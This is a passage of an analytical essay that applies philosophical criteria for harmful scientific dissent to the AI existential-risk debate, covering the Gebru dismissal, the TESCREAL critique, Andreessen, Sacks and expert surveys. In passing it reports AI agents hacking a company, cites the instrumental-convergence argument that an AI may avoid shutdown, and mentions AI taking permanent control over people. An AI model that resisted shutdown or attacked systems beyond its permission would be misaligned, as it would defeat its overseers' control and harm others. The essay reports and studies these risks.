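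Le Bihan and Amadi (2017), in *On Epistemically Detrimental Dissent*, offer an alternative. They argue that only two factors, skewed science and success in spreading it to the public, produce harmful dissent under almost any circumstances. Severe consequences and outside agendas sometimes contribute, but harmful dissent can occur without them. Amadi (2017), in *Epistemically Detrimental Dissent in Climate Science*, explains that outside agendas are not a core factor because economic interests and other outside considerations are inescapable in any science that affects policy, so finding them doesn't distinguish bad dissent from good. This alternative handles HIV denial easily, because it doesn't matter whether the skewed science favors drug companies.

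The original account also has defenders. Paetkau (2024), in *Inductive risk and epistemically detrimental dissent in policy-relevant science*, proposes keeping the four conditions without requiring all of them, and instead weighing together how far a case meets each one. HIV denial could then count as very harmful because its consequences are so severe and its research is so poor. *Epistemic corruption and manufactured doubt* extends the account by arguing that such dissent can also encourage bad intellectual habits in the people working around it.

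### Miller's conditions

Miller thinks the two conditions about producers fail, but that the purpose behind them was sound, namely to prevent an unfair distribution of risk. He replaces the list with three conditions, and dissent that fails any one of them is inappropriate:

1. Political legitimacy: people developed the dissenting view, and made policy from it if they did, through a legitimate process. Such a process might exclude massive lobbying and give affected groups a say.
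2. Fairness: if society accepted the view, the benefits and harms, including the harm if the view is wrong, would fall fairly on different groups.
3. Workable evidential thresholds: the dissenters demand an amount of evidence that allows meaningful conclusions, and they don't knowingly design research so that some results are almost impossible.

Many scientists treat a result as significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. Miller would allow 7% when missing a danger is the greater worry, but not 45%, because that would mean accepting results little better than chance. His example of a rigged design is an industry researcher's experiments on corn that contained a toxin against rootworms. In one experiment, almost all the ladybugs that ate the corn had died after eight days. In the next, the researcher stopped recording after seven days and concluded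 that the corn was safe for ladybugs.

Fairness is harder to judge when people disagree about what the danger is. Those who deny that HIV causes AIDS say HIV drugs cause the symptoms, so to them treatment is the unfair risk. Thabo Mbeki, then South Africa's president, made this view a basis for health policy. Miller proposes judging fairness by whichever view is more likely to come from knowledge. In this case that is the medical consensus, so withholding the drugs was the unfair risk.

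This remedy requires a way to tell knowledge from mere agreement. Miller argues in *When is consensus knowledge based?* that experts probably know something when knowledge is the best explanation of why they agree. He gives three signs of this, each a matter of degree: the experts use the same terms and standards of evidence, which he calls social calibration; several kinds of evidence appear to support the same conclusion; and the people who agree are socially diverse, for example in their politics and in whether they work in the private or public sector.

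Experts can also agree for worse reasons. In 1956 leading American geneticists signed a joint report on atomic radiation that hid major disagreements about safe doses, partly because they feared that physicists would otherwise take over the subject. Experts can also share a bias, or be right by luck, like someone who reads the correct time from a broken watch. Diversity helps with shared bias in particular. If the tobacco industry had funded every study that found passive smoking harmless, the agreement among those studies would be weak evidence, however varied their methods.

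A critic might say this remedy would have favored the astronomers who rejected Copernicus. Miller replies that neither side had knowledge. Copernicus couldn't explain why the stars did not appear to shift as the Earth moved, and the Church had blocked people from exploring alternatives to the accepted view. That seems right, but it means the remedy sometimes favors neither side.

### Four groups in the AI dispute

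The philosophers developed these criteria for medicine and environmental science, and they might not accept the results of extending them to AI. Applying the criteria requires naming the claim that each group rejects.

The AI risk advocates of the 2000s rejected the assumption that nobody needed to prepare for dangerous AI. If they were wrong, they mainly wasted some donors' money and a few people's time. They wanted AI makers to bear costs for public safety, the opposite of what tobacco companies wanted. They also had a small audience, so by Le Bihan and Amadi's account, even poor arguments could not have done much damage.

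The advocates do worst on Miller's condition about evidence. Much of their case concerned machines that did not exist. An advocate who would treat an AI's bad behavior as a sign of danger and its good behavior as a sign of deception has ruled out reassuring results in advance. But most AI researchers had not examined the question, so they had no consensus based on several kinds of evidence, and the advocates were hardly resisting established knowledge.

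AI ethics critics reject the claim that extinction should be a priority. Wrongly rejecting it could be catastrophic, but the critics usually want stricter rules for AI companies, so they aren't protecting producers as tobacco researchers did. Biddle and Leuschner's conditions therefore give no grounds for calling their dissent harmful. This doesn't show that it is harmless, since the conditions fail to identify the denial that HIV causes AIDS as harmful for the same reason. Much of the critics' writing is about priorities and who benefits, and research standards only partly apply to it.

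Fairness depends on whom a mistake would harm. If the critics prevail and are wrong, everyone is in danger, whereas if safety advocates prevail and are wrong, people already harmed by biased or intrusive systems may wait longer for help. Which mistake is less fair depends largely on how likely a catastrophe is, and the two groups disagree about that.

Industry-funded accelerationists come closest to the tobacco case. They oppose rules that would cost AI companies money, and if they are wrong about the danger, the public is exposed to it. But they can answer that delay also harms the public, for instance by postponing new medical treatments. AI companies' owners also share more of the risk than tobacco companies' owners did, because an AI that killed everyone would kill them too. The tobacco comparison works better for smaller disasters, which the owners could survive and still keep their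 profits.

It is harder to show that accelerationists have broken scientific standards. Their posts and slogans may be misleading, but they contain little research to assess. The attacks on safety advocates that Johnston traced show an ability to spread a message, but Le Bihan and Amadi's account also requires skewed science. Miller's condition about political legitimacy is more relevant, because a large enough lobbying campaign could fail it regardless of the quality of its arguments. A safety group that lobbied on the same scale would fail it too.

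Safety advocates tied to AI companies are in a more unusual position because they warn that the industry's own product might kill everyone, which tobacco companies did not do. These warnings could lead to expensive rules, so they don't obviously protect producers. But Miller observes that a producer's interest depends on whether it makes the problem or the solution, and AI companies say they are making both. Strict rules might also hurt small competitors more than a large company that can afford to comply.

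Such advocates may believe that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, which is a reason to restrict the companies. They may also believe that their own company can build it safely enough to continue, which is a reason to leave that company alone. If this second belief is mistaken, the company earns money from it while the public bears most of the danger. Coxon made this kind of accusation in saying that OpenAI and Anthropic were gambling with people's lives. So outsiders should treat a company's research on the safety of its own systems much as they would treat an industry study of bisphenol A, by checking whether the company chose a test that was unlikely to find a problem or stopped it early.

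These verdicts depend on which view counts as the consensus, because only people who reject a widely held claim are dissenters.

| | If the consensus is that AI existential risk is serious | If the consensus is that it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Who dissents | AI ethics critics and accelerationists | Safety advocates |
| Harm if the dissenters prevail and are wrong | A catastrophe that people could have prevented | Wasted money and delays to useful technology |
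| Who bears that harm | Everyone | AI companies, and people who would have benefited sooner |
| Whether the dissenters protect producers | Accelerationists do, ethics critics mostly don't | Mostly not, apart from those who argue that their own company should continue |

An accelerationist might object that the harm in the right-hand column is also severe if the delayed technology would have saved many lives. Even then, an independent safety advocate who used terrible research to delay a cure would not meet Biddle and Leuschner's conditions, because that advocate would not be protecting producers. Anyone's dissent can be tested against these conditions, but they can only identify harmful dissent that favors industry, so they are a poor tool for comparing the two sides. Miller's fairness condition, however, can count against either side.

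### When there is no settled consensus

Miller, in *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2024), holds that where scientists genuinely disagree, nobody may say that the scientific community knows the answer. A few stubborn objectors do not amount to genuine disagreement. Much of his description of hard cases fits AI risk. The claim is inconvenient, companies have a lot of money at stake, political camps fight over it, and the predictions are about long-term trends.

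Surveys can count how many experts hold each view, but Miller's signs of knowledge concern more than numbers, and neither side clearly has them. People in the dispute mean different things by "intelligence" and even by "risk". OpenAI's agents hacked another company in 2026, but it takes a lot more argument to get from that to human extinction, or to rule extinction out. Many safety advocates come from a single movement. Skeptics are more varied, but some think AI is too weak to be dangerous while others think it is powerful and want more of it, so they don't share the background assumptions that Miller looks for.

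If neither view counts as knowledge, Miller's remedy can't settle whose account of the danger to use when judging fairness. In that case, the dispute over AI risk is more like the one over Copernicus than the one over HIV.

Inductive risk doesn't settle the matter either, because both sides can appeal to it. Suppose two people agree that there is a 10% chance that a precaution is needed. One thinks that skipping a needed precaution would be 99 times as bad as taking an unneeded one. That person should take the precaution whenever the chance is above 1%, where the expected losses are equal (1% of 99 against 99% of 1). The other thinks it would be only three times as bad, which puts the threshold at 25%. So the first person should take the precaution and the second should not, even though they agree on all the evidence.

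Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, object to letting social values decide when scientists have enough evidence to accept a claim. They think this encourages wishful thinking and makes it harder for scientists to agree, because disputes about values are harder to settle than disputes about evidence. They would separate the scientific judgment from the decision about what to do. This seems sensible for AI. A government can pay for a precaution against a 10% risk without any scientist declaring that the catastrophe will happen, and people who think the precaution costs too much can object without disputing the 10% estimate.

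*Inconvenient truth and inductive risk in Covid-19 science* describes cases in which experts plausibly changed their standards of evidence to suit the convenient answer. Some health experts played down the value of masks to save supplies for medical workers, and some scientists dismissed the idea of a laboratory leak out of concern about xenophobia. A safety advocate who excuses a weak study because raising alarm is useful would be doing the same thing, as would a skeptic who demands near-proof of danger but accepts a company's assurance of safety.

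Some of the criteria still work without a consensus, because they concern conduct. It is wrong for either side to stop an experiment a day before the bad result, or to overwhelm a critic with demands that other scientists have already met. It is also a fault to claim that scientists agree when reasonable opposing views remain, which Elliott notes some scholars of environmental policy call "manufactured consensus". A safety advocate can do this by saying that experts accept the danger of extinction, and a skeptic can do it by saying that no serious scientist does.

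## How AI ethics critics and accelerationists describe their own position

AI ethics critics and accelerationists want nearly opposite things from governments, but both say they are outsiders opposing a rich movement, centered on effective altruism, that has used fear of extinction to gain influence. Writers in both groups tend not to distinguish the four kinds of dissent (opinion, money, power and punishment), and the evidence they report supports some kinds much better than others.

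### Timnit Gebru and Google

The best-known case of punishment is that of Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team. In 2020 she and several colleagues, including the linguist Emily Bender, wrote a paper on the known problems of large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) reports that the paper had passed Google's internal review, and that the company's head of research, Jeff Dean, had encouraged her to think about the technology's downsides. In November an executive, Megan Kacholia, ordered her to retract the paper or remove the Google team's names from it. On Thanksgiving Day her manager read her a list of objections that he had orders not to send her. By her account, the objections were that the paper was too bleak and that Google had already designed its own systems to avoid the problems.

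Gebru replied that she would remove her name from the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and set up a more open review process. Otherwise she would leave once she'd had time to prepare her team. She also wrote to an email list for women at Google's main AI lab, accusing the company of "silencing marginalized voices". Kacholia rejected her conditions and ended Gebru's employment at once, citing parts of the email to the list as behavior unfit for a manager.

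Gebru says Google fired her, and blames racism, sexism and censorship. Google says she resigned. Dean called the paper subpar and said its authors had not followed the approval process. Both descriptions of her departure have some basis, since she had offered to resign, but only on certain conditions and at a later date. In February Google fired Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader, and accused her of taking confidential documents. Simonite's sources inside the company said Mitchell had been collecting her own notes on alleged discrimination.

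Google got rid of Gebru during a dispute over her paper on the harms of language models, which is good evidence that an AI company punished a critic. But her doubts about AI existential risk were not why Google objected to the paper. Some of the people she later attacked took her side. *How to engage with AI 4 Social Justice actors*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the dismissal of Gebru and Mitchell unfair and says they deserve as much support as possible.

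Two years later, in Wired's *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (2022), Gebru wrote that effective altruism had gained "alarming levels of influence" and that research priorities follow the funding. In her account, rich people who wanted to make superhuman AI safe and beneficial funded OpenAI and later Anthropic. OpenAI's release of GPT-3 in 2020 then started a race to build larger models, which brought the harms she and her colleagues had warned about. She argued that the AI safety field had therefore produced the AI companies, whose products hurt people already at a disadvantage.

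The early history partly supports her, because people worried about AI risk helped found and fund both companies. It is harder to show that there would have been no race without them, since Google and others had commercial reasons to build language models anyway.

Effective altruists who discussed the article online did not see themselves as powerful. One commenter said journalists picked on the movement "like a bully targeting the smallest kids on a playground", though another in the same thread described it as "in some ways essentially an elite movement".

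### The TESCREAL thesis

Gebru and Émile Torres later coined the name TESCREAL for the worldview they blame. It stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four concern improving human beings with technology, spreading into space, creating new kinds of minds and expecting superhuman intelligence fairly soon. Rationalism here means the community Yudkowsky founded to improve people's reasoning. Longtermists believe that the effects of our actions on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

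DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded after leaving Google, summarizes the thesis on its page *The TESCREAL Bundle*. Companies are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work, and Gebru and Torres trace the values behind this goal to the twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics movement. They argue that eugenicists' prejudices remain widespread among the people building AGI, and that these people centralize power while using talk of "safety" to escape accountability.

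The label "TESCREAL" puts safety advocates and accelerationists in one group. Torres thinks that effective altruists and effective accelerationists have "more or less identical" visions of the future. Marc Andreessen, the investor who became the accelerationists' most prominent writer, seemed happy to accept the label. For a while, he called himself a "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile (Torres, 2023, *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*).

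Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, grants part of this. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research and Andreessen wants to speed it up, yet both assume that human minds are not unique and that AI will do a lot to determine the future. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whom a medieval peasant would find very similar because they all believe in elections. But many people hold one of the seven beliefs without the others. An effective altruist, for example, can worry about AI without wanting to live forever or settle other planets.

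Brennan also thinks Torres makes ordinary activities sound sinister. Effective altruists raise money, meet officials and advise each other on how to talk to journalists, as members of any social movement do. Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about facts, because anyone who thought AI might kill everyone within thirty years would worry about it more than about climate change, whatever their philosophy.

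Even if eugenicists inspired the first people to imagine superhuman AI, such AI could still be dangerous. The claim that they did is more useful for explaining why some rich people want to build it.

Torres has faced death threats and harassment for this criticism. Brennan condemns them and denies that any thinker in these movements supports them. Burrell and Metcalf (2024), in *Introduction for the special issue of “Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power”*, argue that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists also seem to limit what researchers can say in mainstream computer science publications. Gebru's experience fits this only in part, because Google tried to stop her paper but a computer science conference published it.

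### How talk of extinction could displace present harms

Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who left Google to join Gebru's institute, brought many of these criticisms to a general audience in their 2025 book *The AI Con*. They treat "doomers" and "boosters" as two versions of the same mistake, because both assume that companies are about to build an immensely powerful machine and so help the companies sell it. Bender and Hanna recommend ridicule as one response to such hype, though ridicule works about as well against a true claim that sounds strange as it does against an empty sales pitch.

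Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a 2025 position paper for the European nonprofit AlgorithmWatch, explain in more detail how worry about extinction could push out other concerns. Attention and money are limited, and longtermists decide how to use them by multiplying the size of a harm by its probability. If 10 quadrillion people could live in the future, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million would be worth 10 billion lives on average, more than everyone alive today, and work on biased hiring software could never compete with that. Müller and Spielkamp conclude that the two concerns could in theory help each other, but that the longtermists' method always puts extinction first.

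They also think the result suits AI companies, which keep their profits if AI stays under control and won't need them if it kills everyone. Worrying about extinction, they argue, costs investors nothing in the near term, while rules against discrimination or pollution would cost them money. Worrying alone is free, but a pause in development or a compulsory safety test would cost money long before any catastrophe.

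The calculation about future people also matters less to the case for worry than Müller and Spielkamp suggest. Brennan points out that hardly anyone has reorganized their life around a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster. Most people who work on AI risk think the danger is fairly likely and fairly near. A 5% chance of killing the 8 billion people now alive means an average of 400 million deaths, without counting anyone unborn. A critic therefore has to dispute the 5%. Müller and Spielkamp correctly say that such figures are only personal judgments, but a figure nobody can measure could be too low as well as too high.

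AlgorithmWatch says its opponents have powerful supporters and "outsized resources", and fit well with the politics of "the current US administration". That last claim was already doubtful in late 2025, when the administration's AI adviser was publicly attacking effective altruists. AlgorithmWatch also says it takes long-term risks seriously and wants safeguards against them, so its dissent is mostly about priorities.

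### A skeptic at an AI risk event

In *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, the artist and researcher Eryk Salvaggio (2025) gives a more personal account of being in the minority. He compares attending a conference on the dangers of AGI to "a church service for someone else's faith". People there treated his doubts as a lack of imagination or knowledge. In policy meetings, he writes, anyone who raised such doubts first apologized for sounding like a skeptic, and using unfamiliar terms marked a person as an outsider.

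Salvaggio is unusually generous to the people he disagrees with, describing them as well-meaning experts and the group as "not full of cynics and frauds". He doesn't report losing work or invitations. He complains that people who warn of extinction persuade lawmakers and journalists more easily, partly because decades of science fiction have prepared the audience, and that questions about corporate power then seem too political to raise.

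His experience is believable, but a conference about the dangers of AGI mostly attracts people who believe in them. A safety advocate at a conference on algorithmic bias might feel just as lonely. He called AI "hopelessly stupid" in October 2025, and nine months later OpenAI's agents hacked another company, so some of what he took for blind faith may have been a reasonable judgment about the technology.

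AI ethics critics claim to be outsiders in all four senses. Their texts best support the claim that they have been punished, at least in Gebru's case, and they make a reasonable case that they have less money than the companies and donors they criticize. Their claim to lack power is weaker if power includes influence over public debate. Pirate Wires' *Robots Are Racist*, a hostile article, says Gebru is the AI ethicist the press loves most. Brennan mentions that Scientific American and the Financial Times have published endorsements of the TESCREAL idea.

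### Baptists and bootleggers

Andreessen co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies. In June 2023, a few days after the heads of the leading AI companies signed the statement on extinction, he published a 7,000-word defense of AI. He said he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*).

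Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, borrows an idea that the economist Bruce Yandle had introduced forty years earlier to explain who supports regulation. His version has four steps:

1. Campaigns for new rules attract "Baptists", who sincerely believe the rules will prevent a disaster, and "Bootleggers", who expect to profit from them. In the 1920s devout Christians wanted to ban alcohol, and criminals got rich selling it illegally.
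2. In AI, the Baptists are people who really fear extinction. The Bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if the government approved a few AI companies and kept out startups and free, open-source software.
3. The Bootleggers tend to win, because they are cynical and the Baptists are naive. After the 2008 financial crisis, reformers wanted to break up banks that were "too big to fail". Congress passed a law in 2010, and the same banks grew much larger.
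4. AI regulation will therefore protect big companies from competition, even if the Baptists are sincere and even if they are right.

The argument gives lawmakers a good reason to check who would benefit from a proposed rule. But it concerns the effects of regulation, and by the fourth step Andreessen has allowed that the danger might be real. If it is, regulation might be worth having even if it makes the market less competitive. One banking law is also weak evidence that Bootleggers usually win.

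Andreessen's history of Prohibition leaves out the brewers and distillers, who had a financial interest in keeping alcohol legal. An investor in AI companies is in much the same position. Andreessen repeated his Prohibition comparison in July 2023 on a podcast that his firm sponsored, according to Fortune (2023).

Andreessen also applies the word "Bootlegger" to researchers whom universities, think tanks or activist groups pay to "foster AI panic". These people don't fit his definition, since a university researcher gains nothing when a big company shuts out a small one. He may mean that being paid for an opinion makes a person less reliable. That is a fair rule, but it would also count against him, since he ends the essay by promising his firm's support to people building AI.

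Andreessen says that attacking motives is not enough, and he also addresses the danger itself. He calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error". He argues that animals fight to survive because evolution made them that way, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, so it has no goals. However, the usual argument for AI risk doesn't require a living machine. A chess program isn't alive, but it defends its king because doing so helps it win. Andreessen makes a stronger point when he asks what observation would prove the safety advocates wrong and how anyone would know that danger was near.

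He then returns to motives and compares AI risk to an apocalyptic cult, quoting a definition of such cults as groups that expect a fundamental transformation of society. His own essay comes close to meeting this definition, since he predicts a "material utopia" if AI ever replaces all human labor. But he doesn't predict a disaster that only believers survive, so the comparison fits him less well than it fits the most extreme safety advocates.

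### Rebels and conquerors

Andreessen went further in October 2023 with *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which begins "We are being lied to" and describes a sixty-year "demoralization campaign" against technology. He says the campaign has used names such as "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "sustainability". The enemies he lists include the "know-it-all credentialed expert worldview", bureaucracy and regulatory capture, and he praises "rebelling against the status quo". But he also writes, "We are not victims, we are conquerors", and calls a victim mentality a curse. He seems to want the appeal of being an outsider without admitting to any weakness.

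The manifesto ends with a list of "patron saints", and the first two are anonymous Twitter accounts, Beff Jezos and bayeslord. Both belong to a movement called effective accelerationism, or e/acc, which began online in 2022 and whose name is a play on effective altruism. Its followers believe that unrestricted technological progress, especially in AI, will solve problems such as poverty and war. They call their opponents "doomers" and "decels", and see themselves as a counterweight to people who urge caution. In December 2023, Forbes identified the person behind Beff Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who was starting an AI hardware company.

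The people running a few anonymous accounts had a decent claim to be outsiders when the heads of the leading AI companies were warning of extinction. That claim weakened once a billionaire investor adopted their cause.

It is also unclear whether accelerationists think they are in the minority. Andreessen calls the people who want to restrict what AI may say a "small and isolated coterie" and tells them that most of the world does not share their ideology, but he thinks they have allies throughout "our elite power structures". He is claiming that his side has majority support but lacks power, and he bases this on his memories of disputes over social media rather than on surveys or examples from AI.

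### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

David Sacks brought the same accusations into the White House as Trump's AI czar. In an October 2025 essay, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called AI "a real and mysterious creature" (404 Media, *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*). Sacks replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that a company bends regulation to serve its own interests, so in Andreessen's terms Sacks was calling Anthropic a Bootlegger. Sacks also held the company mainly responsible for a "frenzy" of state laws that he said was hurting startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

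Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later, Amodei published a long statement against what he called inaccurate claims. He quoted Vice President JD Vance's remark that AI would probably both help and hurt people, and wrote that this "perfectly captures our view" (Axios, *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash*, 2025). The investor Reid Hoffman called Anthropic "one of the good guys", though Fortune (2025) reported that his firm had invested in it.

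These replies mostly show that Anthropic wanted to get along with the government. The rules the company supported are better evidence for judging the charge. The month before, California had passed an AI safety law, backed by Anthropic, that puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Such a law would be an unlikely way to keep startups out of the market. Anthropic might still hope for other rules that favor it, so this doesn't fully clear the company. Sacks had not changed his mind by August 2026, when he was no longer AI czar. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports that he repeated the charge on his podcast.

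In November 2025, Sacks also blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of charities. According to *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025), he relied on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of groups concerned with AI existential risk and traced much of their money to a few donors in effective altruism. She concluded that the movement was "top down". As a sign of its effect, Sacks cited a poll in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States.

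The poll does not show what caused the difference. China and the United States also differ in media, politics and rates of economic growth, and Sacks did not compare American opinion before and after the donations.

Open Philanthropy, the largest of the donors, replied that AI has enormous potential as well as unprecedented risks, and that politicians of both parties agree. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, answered Roytburg more directly, saying that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not the fears that the billionaires paid to spread. This is a good objection, although many Americans also tell pollsters that AI might destroy humanity. Adelstein added that a risk doesn't become less serious because some rich people believe in it.

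Sacks had some grounds for saying that public opinion was against him, since his own poll showed it. But he was advising the president from the White House, so it is hard to argue that he lacked power. Neither he nor Andreessen names anyone who lost a job for wanting faster AI. Andreessen complains that critics paint AI engineers as "reckless villains", which is unpleasant but much less serious than what happened to Gebru.

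### Where the AI companies belong

The two groups agree about effective altruism's donors and about little else. Each also counts the other as part of the establishment.

| | According to AI ethics critics | According to accelerationists |
|---|---|---|
| Effective altruist donors and charities | Establishment | Establishment |
| AI companies that warn of extinction | Establishment: they use the warnings to sell AI and avoid accountability | Establishment: they use the warnings to get rules that shut out rivals |
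| AI startups and their investors | Establishment | Outsiders |
| AI ethics researchers | Outsiders | Establishment: paid "doomers" |

These categories can become too broad to be informative. Gebru's list of effective altruism's billionaires includes the investor Peter Thiel, whom Müller and Spielkamp cite as campaigning for more freedom for entrepreneurs. Andreessen's "doomers" include both Yudkowsky, who wants to stop AI development, and people whose main concern is hate speech. When groups are defined this loosely, almost anyone can find a powerful opponent to dissent from.

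AI ethics critics think that warning that their products might kill everyone helps AI companies avoid regulation, while accelerationists think it helps them obtain it. Both could be right if they have different rules in mind. A large company might welcome an expensive licensing system that small rivals can't afford, but resist rules on discrimination, working conditions or energy use. Anyone can check this by comparing the bills a company supports with the ones it lobbies against. If it supports safety rules that exempt startups and doesn't oppose rules on issues like discrimination, neither group's explanation fits it very well.

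## Which side is in the minority among experts

Dissent in opinion is the easiest of the four kinds of dissent to count. Pollsters have asked AI researchers, forecasters, AI safety leaders and the public whether AI could destroy humanity. Each side can find a poll in which it is outnumbered, partly because these groups disagree and partly because the polls ask about different disasters.

### What AI researchers say

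The best-known surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. In October 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published at six leading AI research venues and got 2,778 replies, a response rate of about 15%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the results. Each researcher answered one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Everyone also got a fourth question, about the long-run effects of machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people.

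| Question in 2023 | Median answer | Share answering at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment? | 5% | 47% |
| Will human inability to control AI cause it? | 10% | 51% |
| Will AI advances cause it within 100 years? | 5% | 41% |
| Will the long-run effects be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)"? | 5% | 38% |

The mean answer to the first question was 16.2%, more than three times the median, because some people gave very high numbers. The mean answer to the last question was 9%.

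Skeptics can find support in the same survey, in which 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, and 55% said that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. Yet 70% wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more. The typical AI researcher surveyed in 2023 apparently thought the public was worried for the wrong reasons, but that there was still a real chance of disaster.

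Several researchers invited to take the AI Impacts survey criticized it in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part, objecting that some required respondents to assume machines would one day outperform humans at everything. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction. Margaret Mitchell, then at Hugging Face, complained that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Others pointed out that some of AI Impacts' funding came from effective altruists.

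The assumption Dietterich objects to appears only in the fourth question in the table, and the medians for the other three were at least as high. Mitchell's complaint is harder to answer, because many AI ethics critics publish at those conferences and nobody knows how much their answers would have changed the results.

Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, used AI Impacts' *FAQ* to respond to other complaints. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so most people couldn't have known the survey would ask about extinction. About 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey, which means few left in protest. Her strongest evidence is that respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%, so an influx of worried specialists can't explain the headline result. Grace accepts that AI safety researchers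 were probably keener to respond, and that it is unclear how many respondents had literal extinction in mind.

Smaller surveys of researchers give a less consistent picture. In 2022, Michael and colleagues polled people who had published at computational linguistics conferences, in a survey cited by Grace and colleagues. The target population was 6,323 people, of whom 327 answered. Among those respondents, 64% rejected the statement that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as nuclear war. By that measure, the worried were clearly in the minority in the branch of AI closest to chatbots shortly before ChatGPT appeared.

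Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at a leading AI conference, and got 111 responses, a rate of about 10%. (P(doom) is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Field asked how far they agreed with nine statements, on a scale from one to five:

- 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (mean 3.92, standard deviation 1.13).
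- 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated (mean 3.13, standard deviation 1.19).

The two percentages add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of the experts agreed with both statements. Both safety advocates and skeptics could cite these people as allies.

Field suspects that some experts are skeptical because they don't know the arguments. Of the experts surveyed, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence (the argument that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to avoid shutdown) or knew only the name. Those who knew it better were less likely to call the risks overstated. But the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation, and it may partly reflect that people who find the worry silly have little reason to read about it. Field also had the experts read short passages, three of them warning about advanced technology, and their opinions barely changed.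 This is weak evidence against the idea that skeptics only need to hear the arguments.

Opinion may have shifted since the 2023 survey, in which 35% said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future and 39% chose faster progress. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey of AI researchers in which more than half favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The questions differ too much for an exact comparison, but a skeptic who opposes any slowdown now seems to be in the minority among the researchers surveyed.

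### Forecasters and safety leaders

Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions over short periods, are much less worried than AI researchers. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, from the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute, describes a tournament that brought superforecasters and experts together from June to October 2022. The organizers recruited participants instead of sampling a profession, so a response rate would mean little.

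The median superforecaster, out of 88, gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median among AI experts was 3%, and among 15 specialists in existential risk it was 4.75%. These groups were small, and the 95% confidence interval for the AI experts' median ran from 0.49% to 10%. Estimates for an AI-caused catastrophe, a broader category than extinction, were higher but just as far apart: 2.1% for superforecasters and 12% for AI experts, according to Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?*

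In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute then ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find the source of their dispute. It chose 22 people because they disagreed about AI risk. The 11 "skeptics" were nine superforecasters and two experts. The 11 "concerned" participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by others in effective altruism.

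They spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing. The median skeptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Each group learned to summarize the other's arguments well, but they hardly moved:

| | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% |
| Skeptical group | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates cited events outside the project, saying that officials and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4.

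The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent testers would find AI systems able to operate on their own and resist being shut down. The institute calculated that learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between the groups on average. The disagreement also reflected broader views about the world. Skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, whereas the concerned group started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Skeptics were also less willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps.

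Some of the gap came from the definition of "existential catastrophe", which meant extinction or a collapse that kept the world's economy or population tiny for a million years. AI taking permanent control of a large and prosperous human population would not count, although many safety advocates would call that an existential catastrophe. When the institute asked instead about severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, including very low well-being and a large fall in population, the skeptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%.

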